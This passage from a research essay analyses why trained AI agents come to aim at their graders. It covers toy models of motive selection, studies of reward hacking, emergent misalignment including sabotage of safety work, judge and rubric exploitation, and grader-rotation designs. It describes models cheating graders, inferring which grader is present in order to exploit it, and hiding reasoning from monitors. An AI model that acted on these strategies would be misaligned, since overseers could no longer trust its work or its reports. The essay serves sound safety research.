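
The second factor is positive as long as the third option has some probability, since that keeps the average below r*. If option 1 starts out more likely than option 2, the first factor is positive too, so the ratio π₁/π₂ grows. The ratio never returns to 1, because it would have to fall while π₁ was still larger than π₂, and the equation shows that it grows in that case.

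Suppose an agent in the rooms starts out delivering the cup because of the request in 12% of its attempts, delivering it to satisfy the checker in 8%, and failing in the other 80%. According to these equations, when its success rate reaches 99%, the first two shares are about 89% and 10%. The ratio between them has grown from 1.5 to about 8.5, even though both kinds of delivery earn the same reward.

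Geodesic applies the same equations to motives by giving each motive the average reward of the actions it leads to. In one simulation, an aligned and a misaligned motive did equally well in training, but the misaligned one failed at the task outside training. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two looked identical during training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well afterwards.

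Real training estimates the gradient from a limited batch of attempts, so chance also affects the outcome. When Geodesic started the two best options exactly equal, separate runs came to favor different ones, and small batches with large steps made the runs differ more.

Geodesic does not present this as proof about language models. The toy model has one task and three options, and its exact behavior depends on the softmax. Geodesic also suggests that scheming may explain obedient actions slightly less well than sincere obedience does, because a schemer sometimes defects. Training could then shift toward the sincere motive even if that motive started out much rarer.

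### When cheating earns more

Geodesic also considers an agent that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and has a hack that always works. Honest work earns 0.8 on average, and the hack earns 1. The table applies the equation for the scores to two moments in training.

| | Honest work | Hack | Neither | Average reward | Push on honest work | Push on hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.09 | +0.071 | +0.009 |
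| Late | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.802 | −0.002 | +0.002 |

Early on, the agent tries honest work ten times as often as the hack, so training reinforces honest work nearly eight times as strongly, even though it gets less reward. Once nearly every attempt is honest, honest work gets slightly less reward than average, and training reinforces only the hack.

From that point, the hack's share p grows at the rate 2g · p²(1 − p)², where g is the difference in reward, here 0.2. In the equation's units of time, a hack that starts at 1% of attempts takes about 270 units to reach half, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 2,530. The time is roughly inversely proportional to the starting share, so a better start delays the hack by making it rarer.

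Geodesic's simulations show the same pattern. When the hack was as likely as honest work at the start, the agent learned the hack. When the hack was rarer, the agent learned the honest solution first and turned to the hack only with more training. With small batches, the agent sometimes went straight to the hack even when it started out rarer, because a few early samples were enough to reinforce it. But training never strengthens a hack that the agent never tries.

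### A model made of several characters

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models in which these effects are easy to observe. They describe a model as a weighted mixture of policies:

π_w(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and wᵢ is the weight on policy i. Each policy can behave differently on different kinds of tasks. If reinforcement learning changes only the weights, then the weight on every policy that earns less than the maximum reward eventually shrinks toward zero. Among the policies that tie for the maximum, those that start with more weight increase their lead over the others.

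The first experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Every multiple-choice question had the label A or B. Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and Bob did the opposite. After training on 1,500 transcripts of the two, the model answered as each of them about half the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model almost always became Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, though the two sets were identical except for the label. Training on B questions selected Bob instead. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

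A larger version had six labels and twenty characters, each of whom answered questions under three of the labels. Training on A, D and F selected the one character who answered all three, and accuracy on B, C and E dropped to zero. Training on three kinds of questions instead of one did not produce a model that answered all six, because no character in the mixture did. If training only reweights what a model already contains, more varied training can only select among the model's existing policies.

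Another experiment labeled questions by year. Three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. They supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the transcripts, and at first the model mostly followed the 2024 character. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions rewarded the 2025 and 2026 characters equally, but the 2025 character, which had three times as many transcripts as the 2026 character, ended up with 81% of the responses. Further training on 2026 questions, which only the 2026 character answered, raised that character's share to 96%.

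The likelier character won when earnings were tied, but lost once another character earned more. This is only modest evidence for the first half, because the researchers didn't vary the starting shares. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because none of the three characters answered them.

The researchers put these characters into the models, gave them names that the characters announced in every answer, and labeled the questions. They tried making each feature more realistic separately but found it hard to make them all realistic at once. The experiments show that training can select among existing policies, but not that an ordinary pretrained model is a mixture of policies. Research on mathematical reasoning gives the idea some support outside artificial cases. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviors that models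 learned in pretraining.

### Choosing the prior

Developers can influence this starting point through the text they train on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the data contained about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either the aligned or the misaligned action.

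The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. Some scenarios matched the synthetic documents. Others came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers wrote no documents about those. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Training data | Matching scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
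| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. All four models then had the same further training, imitating good answers and learning from pairs of better and worse ones. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned action in 9% of the matching scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining kept most of the benefit.

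After the further training, the model pretrained with misaligned examples unexpectedly did better than the one pretrained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

On this simple test, a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so some of the 45% may reflect poor understanding of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that the invariance argument is about. Their results show that a prior can survive some later training, but not that it survives pressure from reward.

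### What a rewarded action suggests about the model

Reward can also change a model's character as a side effect. In an Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models facts about reward hacks, then trained them in environments with graders they could exploit. As Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work.

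MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which presents the exploit as permitted. According to the essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, this changed how the models behaved elsewhere even when their behavior in training stayed the same.

As an explanation, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training episode is evidence about what the Assistant is like. They compare inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

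In a simplified form, the probability of a persona after an episode is

P(persona | action, prompt) ∝ P(action | persona, prompt) · P(persona)

Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would add a security flaw to a program without being asked in 50% of cases, and a helpful one would do so by mistake in 1%. One such flaw raises the probability of malice to about 34%. If the prompt asks for a flawed program and both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often, the probability stays at 1%. (The numbers are invented, and gradient descent need not follow Bayes' rule.)

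A pretrained model can learn different lessons from the same grader, exploit and reward, depending on how the prompt frames the exploit. This counts against the idea that reward alone fixes the goal, so a constant success signal would not be enough to predict what the model comes to want.

However, inoculation prompting doesn't show that the model has no interest in reward, because the model might learn to exploit any grader when it thinks it has permission. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* acknowledges that no existing result cleanly separates the effect of a model's motives from the effect of its actions. But it cites further evidence that motives matter, a finding that training on correct solutions can still increase cheating if the model considered exploits in the reasoning that led to them.

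### Rewarding good conduct in a small part of training

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behavior spreads in the same way. They replaced 5% of an ordinary mixture of reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A comparison model started from the same point and was trained on the ordinary mixture alone, with the same amount of computation.

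The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. It did better by a statistically significant margin on 30 tests and worse by a significant margin on three. In another run, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

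Another run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. So the rewards mattered, not just the subject of the conversations.

Rewarding honest health advice probably reduced cheating in code because the model already had some general concept of honest conduct. A network trained only to solve mazes has no comparable concept. The result also shows that good conduct can transfer widely, which matters for the argument that training favors reasoning about reward because such reasoning transfers between environments.

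Some of the gain came with more caution, as the trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But on questions that neither model refused, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 tests. On tests drawn from real use, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained models to give harmful medical advice. Scores on general questions about alignment fell by 0.07 for the model trained on the traits and by 0.46 for a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The smaller drop may be due to the traits, or to reinforcement learning of any kind, since the comparison model had none. If any reinforcement learning has this effect, a long training run could also entrench bad traits.

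### How long the prior lasts

Long reinforcement learning may instead gradually weaken a good prior. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* argues that a model's character can drift during this stage, because the training can use at least as much computation as pretraining, on data very unlike human text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this more directly. Researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, using aligned examples for one copy and misaligned examples for another. They then trained both copies and an unaltered third on math, coding and reasoning problems, mostly through reinforcement learning and without safety training.

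On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the copy with aligned examples still did best and the copy with misaligned examples worst, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. These two copies did about equally well on most tests of conversation, and both did at least as well as the unaltered one. The copy with misaligned examples came out ahead on one of these tests. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly.

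Reinforcement learning may have erased the prior, or the documents may never have affected behavior far from the situations they described. The second explanation seems more likely, because reinforcement learning did not erase the differences on the scenarios closest to those in the documents. The documents may also have been too few, as OpenAI acknowledges. In any of these cases, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a modest number of good examples will protect a model everywhere.

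Geodesic Research, whose members led the original pretraining study, now concedes that alignment pretraining is not "a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through production training. The group is testing how well different starting points hold up under reinforcement learning on realistic agent tasks.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an AI's behavior their account explains. They leave open whether a model could have a source of agency outside the Assistant persona, and whether this might change in future systems. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* cites their observation that networks can reach superhuman performance from random weights through reinforcement learning alone. Goal-directed behavior therefore doesn't have to come from a character in the pretraining text, and the more a developer relies on reinforcement learning, the less the persona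 may explain.

The evidence so far is consistent with the toy model, in which the prior decides between motives that earn equal reward. Similarly, maze agents kept earlier goals when later training gave them no reason to drop them. When one motive earns more reward, the prior matters less and mainly determines how long the other motives last.

The time this takes depends on the size of the difference. If an agent can gain only an extra 2% of the reward by aiming at the checker, g is 0.02 instead of 0.2, and a motive that starts at 1% needs about 2,700 units of training to reach half of all attempts instead of 270. Similar environments can shorten that time if the motive transfers between them. This is also why critical diversity depends on how common reasoning about reward is at the start.

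The growth of grader-following during o3's training suggests that a prior can lose ground in practice, even where successful hacks are rare.

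## Changing the graders as well as the tasks

If an agent aims at its grader because the grader never changes, there is an obvious remedy, which is to change the grader too. In the rooms, the agent would still have to put the requested object on the marked spot, but developers could vary:

- the kind of grader, such as a script, a reward model, a model with a rubric or a person;
- its criteria, such as how close to the center of the spot the object has to be;
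- the evidence it sees, such as a sticker, a weight, a photograph or a recording of the whole episode;
- the source of the reward, meaning who or what records the number, and where.

In the terms of IRM, each combination of a room and a grader is now an environment. A feature z has a stable relation to reward only if

P(reward = 1 | z, g) is the same for every grader g

If there are enough graders, they differ in the right ways, and they are equally accurate, IRM would therefore drop the sticker's position, which matters to only some graders, and keep the requested object's position. Varying the source of the reward has less effect, because training still has to get the reward number from somewhere.

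### Five graders with separate flaws

Ordinary training reinforces an exploit according to how much reward it still brings on average. Suppose developers use five graders equally often, and each has its own flaw that an agent can exploit in 10% of the episodes it grades. A habit that exploits one flaw is then rewarded in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of all episodes, compared with 10% if that grader were the only one.

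The habit may even lose reward overall. Suppose stickers come loose in 10% of rooms, but only one grader in five looks at stickers. Moving a loose sticker then earns a 1 in 2% of episodes and nothing in the other 8%. If the agent could have delivered the cup in half of that 8%, the habit loses reward in 4% of episodes and gains it in only 2%.

Other strategies keep their full value. Exploiting a flaw that all five graders share still works in 10% of episodes. So does a policy that identifies the grader and then picks the matching exploit, because 5 × 0.2 × 10% = 10%. If it identifies the grader correctly with probability q, it works in 10q% of episodes, or 2% if it can only guess. Sometimes an agent doesn't need to identify the grader, because a written answer can exploit several graders' weaknesses at once by being long, confident and full of bullet points.

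Developers could instead have all five graders score every episode and use the lowest score. The table shows how often each strategy earns reward under the two arrangements.

| What the agent exploits | One random grader per episode | All five grade, lowest score counts |
|---|---|---|
| One grader's own flaw | 2% | 0% |
| The flaw of whichever grader is present | 10% | – |
| All five separate flaws at once | up to 10% | about 0.001%, if the opportunities are independent |
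| A flaw that all five share | 10% | 10% |

Using the lowest score leaves the agent no single grader to identify, but it makes wrongful rejections accumulate. If each of the five graders independently rejects 5% of correct deliveries, all five accept only about 77% of them (0.95⁵). An agent that simply fetches then fails more often, and knowing what makes graders reject a delivery becomes more useful.

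*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives some evidence that an exploit's average payoff matters. The researchers trained a small model on math problems with other language models as judges. For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In the 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit its judge, the kind with the highest product always took hold first. The kind the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six. No kind took hold in those runs if it started out earning fewer than about 1.9 rewards per training step.

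Each run had one judge. If the result carries over to a mixture, a trick that earns five rewards per step from one judge would earn only one when four other judges reject it, and might never spread. That protection could be temporary, though. In three of four runs that set a common trick against a rarer one with a higher acceptance rate, the rarer trick later replaced the common one, although it had started below 1.9. A flaw that every grader shares would have the same advantage over flaws that only one of them has. (The model almost never produced these answers naturally, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning.)

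### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first combined graders to stop models from exploiting errors in a single reward model. Averaging five graders' scores gives each answer the same expected reward as picking one of the five at random, so these experiments are also relevant to rotating graders.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment, and in some experiments they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the data. Besides the average and the lowest score, they tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

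R = mean − λ · variance

Suppose five models each give one answer a score of 1, and give another answer scores of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Both answers have a mean score of 1, but the variances are 0 and 4. With λ = 0.5, the first answer keeps its score of 1 and the second drops to −1. The penalty lowers an answer's score when one model is badly mistaken, but not when all five make the same mistake.

When Coste and colleagues used the ensembles to pick the best of many sampled answers, averaging the scores still favored worse answers under heavy selection if the labels were noisy. Using the lowest score or applying the penalty avoided this. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced the problem but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

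*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. It compared ensembles of reward models that shared the same pretraining with ensembles whose members were each pretrained with a different random seed. The separately pretrained ensembles were more diverse and worked better. When they were used to pick the best of many summaries, the result beat the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

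Even so, five bad habits persisted. For example, lists appeared in about 8% of the answers that human raters had compared, but in roughly half of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble scored these answers highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can push a model's answers so far from the reward models' data that they all extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. When that happens, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

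### Errors that judges share

Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", with other language models as judges. When they made the judges strict enough to discourage guessing, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states. One of the models had correctly answered only twelve questions about such capitals among the 750 used in training. After one judge rejected eleven of those answers, the model was tested on new questions and refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known.

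A majority vote of five judges hardly helped. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the trained models stopped answering 85% and 95% of the questions in the category. The models still knew the capitals, since they usually named them when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

Errors about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. So a grader's scattered errors may do little harm beyond the tasks where they occur, while an error about a whole kind of question spreads. A model could learn to avoid that kind of question without any concept of a judge.

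A different kind of grader did much better than a vote of similar ones. When Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its earlier samples agreed on, the model refused only about a tenth of the former capitals. They didn't combine this grader with the judges, so we don't know how well the two would work together.

Stronger judges reduce the number of shared errors more than they change what kind of errors they are. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), one judge scored answers against written criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the results. With a weak judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited early in training, and 65% at the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between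 15% and 21%.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors, but both judges made the same types in nearly the same proportions. For instance, both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. The rubric was another shared source of error. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric and the original model's when they didn't. Rotating the judges but keeping the rubric would leave that problem in every environment.

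Counting errors is therefore a poor way to compare sets of graders. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two repairs to a grader could remove the same number of errors yet lead to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Yudelson and Ivanov's coding models had also exploited the one thing their varied tests had in common.

### Changing the criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of changing criteria in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria in each rubric. A stronger judge that played no part in the training then scored the models on other sets of questions. The table shows the judge's average scores for the largest model late in training.

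| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

On the science questions, all three versions still fell from their best scores, by 21.5, 18.0 and 16.4 points respectively. Changing the criteria slowed the exploitation but didn't stop it. Training used the same judge throughout, so any mistakes in how it read the criteria remained.

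Yang and colleagues show that, before a standard rescaling step, randomly ignoring some criteria changes only the size of the average push on the model. Any benefit must then come from the variation between steps. This resembles the matrix sensing result, where alternating between environments suppressed a cue that pooled training kept. However, Yang and colleagues offer their own explanation only as an intuition.

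Repeated criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out in only 12.5% of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria as a group, which improved the scores further.

Other methods rewrite the criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses rubrics that evolve during training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), *DR Tulu* adds rules against new exploits as they appear. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the model and a rubric generator together. As *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, rubrics that change during training adapt only to behavior the model has already produced. The model can therefore earn reward from an exploit before a new rule stops it.

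Some developers combine different kinds of graders. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses exact checks alongside model judges, and limits each judge's input to the information it needs. *VeriGate* (2026) combines a model that scores reasoning steps with a check of the final answer. When the step scores were the only reward, they rose quickly while the answers hardly improved. Such combinations can make a grader much harder to fool, but the grader is still constant if every episode uses the same combination.

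### Satisfying whichever grader is in use

Even if no two graders shared a flaw, an agent could still follow the general rule "find out what the current grader accepts and provide it". Dretske's reply could not exclude this rule, which is as invariant as "put the requested object on the marked spot".

Varying the graders could make this rule more useful. Each new grader makes some old exploits worthless, so an agent that relies on habits has to learn new ones. According to Redwood Research, an agent that already aims at its reward mainly needs to update its beliefs about what earns reward, so it can adapt after very little training. The bandit players learned to infer which arm gave reward because that arm kept changing, and changing graders could teach agents to infer what each new grader rewards. An agent that simply does the task wouldn't have to adapt, as long as the graders accept good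 work.

Which rule earns more reward then depends partly on whether the agent can tell which kind of grader it faces. Mixed training for language models probably makes this fairly easy. Developers often grade math by the final answer, code by running tests and medical advice by a rubric, so the agent can infer the kind of grader from the subject. To vary the grader independently of the subject, developers would have to grade the *same* coding tasks by tests in some episodes and by a reviewer in others.

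They could also choose what to check after the agent has finished. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task where a model converts six digits into six pairs and joins them into a 12-digit answer, but the grader checks only the last pair. Five graders that all checked only that pair would be no better than one. Suppose the grader instead picked one of the six pairs at random after the agent had answered. An agent that worked out only the last pair and guessed the rest, with four possible values for each, would pass 37.5% of the time (1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4), while a correct answer would always pass.

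This works because the possible checks cover the whole answer. Redwood Research expects that when work is hard to check, a reward-seeking agent will guess how someone might check it and try to meet that whole range of criteria. If the criteria cover everything that matters, meeting them amounts to doing the task well. Otherwise, the agent can neglect whatever no grader looks at.

Graders given different evidence can cover more cases together. Redwood Research suggests examining a model's written reasoning or internal activity to see how it reaches its decisions, because such a check tends to fail in different cases from a check of the result alone. But training against this check could teach the model to make its reasoning look innocent, which would make the check uninformative.

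### An experiment on changing graders

No published experiment appears to have varied the graders and then measured reward-seeking. The studies of ensembles and rubrics measured the quality of answers, which can improve even if a model becomes more focused on what its grader rewards.

A direct test could train several copies of one language model on the same coding tasks for the same number of steps, changing only the graders.

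| Version | Graders | What the agent can learn about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | One, with a flaw exploitable in 10% of episodes | It is always the same |
| Hidden rotation | Five, each with its own 10% flaw | Nothing, because the choice comes after the work |
| Visible rotation | The same five | The prompt names the grader |
| Shared flaw | Five that differ but share one 10% flaw | Nothing, because the choice comes after the work |
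| Accurate | Five without known flaws | Nothing, because the choice comes after the work |

Researchers would measure the grader gap, which compares copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. They could measure it at several checkpoints, since Højmark and colleagues suggest that the gap could serve as a monitoring signal during training. The documents that instill the beliefs should describe a new grader that none of the versions trained with. Otherwise, the constant version might respond more strongly because it trained more with that grader. Researchers should also run the constant version with each of the five graders in turn, in case one flaw is unusually easy to find.

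If the grader becomes a goal because it stays constant, the gap should grow less under both kinds of rotation than with a constant grader. If variety teaches the model to infer what graders reward, the gap should grow most under visible rotation. A rise in the gap in the accurate version would suggest that reinforcement learning has some effect that doesn't depend on exploitable flaws. Because the measured rates vary somewhat between rounds of fine-tuning, the experiment would need several runs of each version to detect small effects.

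Researchers should also count how often each version cheats. Hidden rotation might make cheating rare even though the gap grows as much as it does with a constant grader. In that case, changing the graders would have removed the opportunities to cheat but not the tendency to follow the grader.
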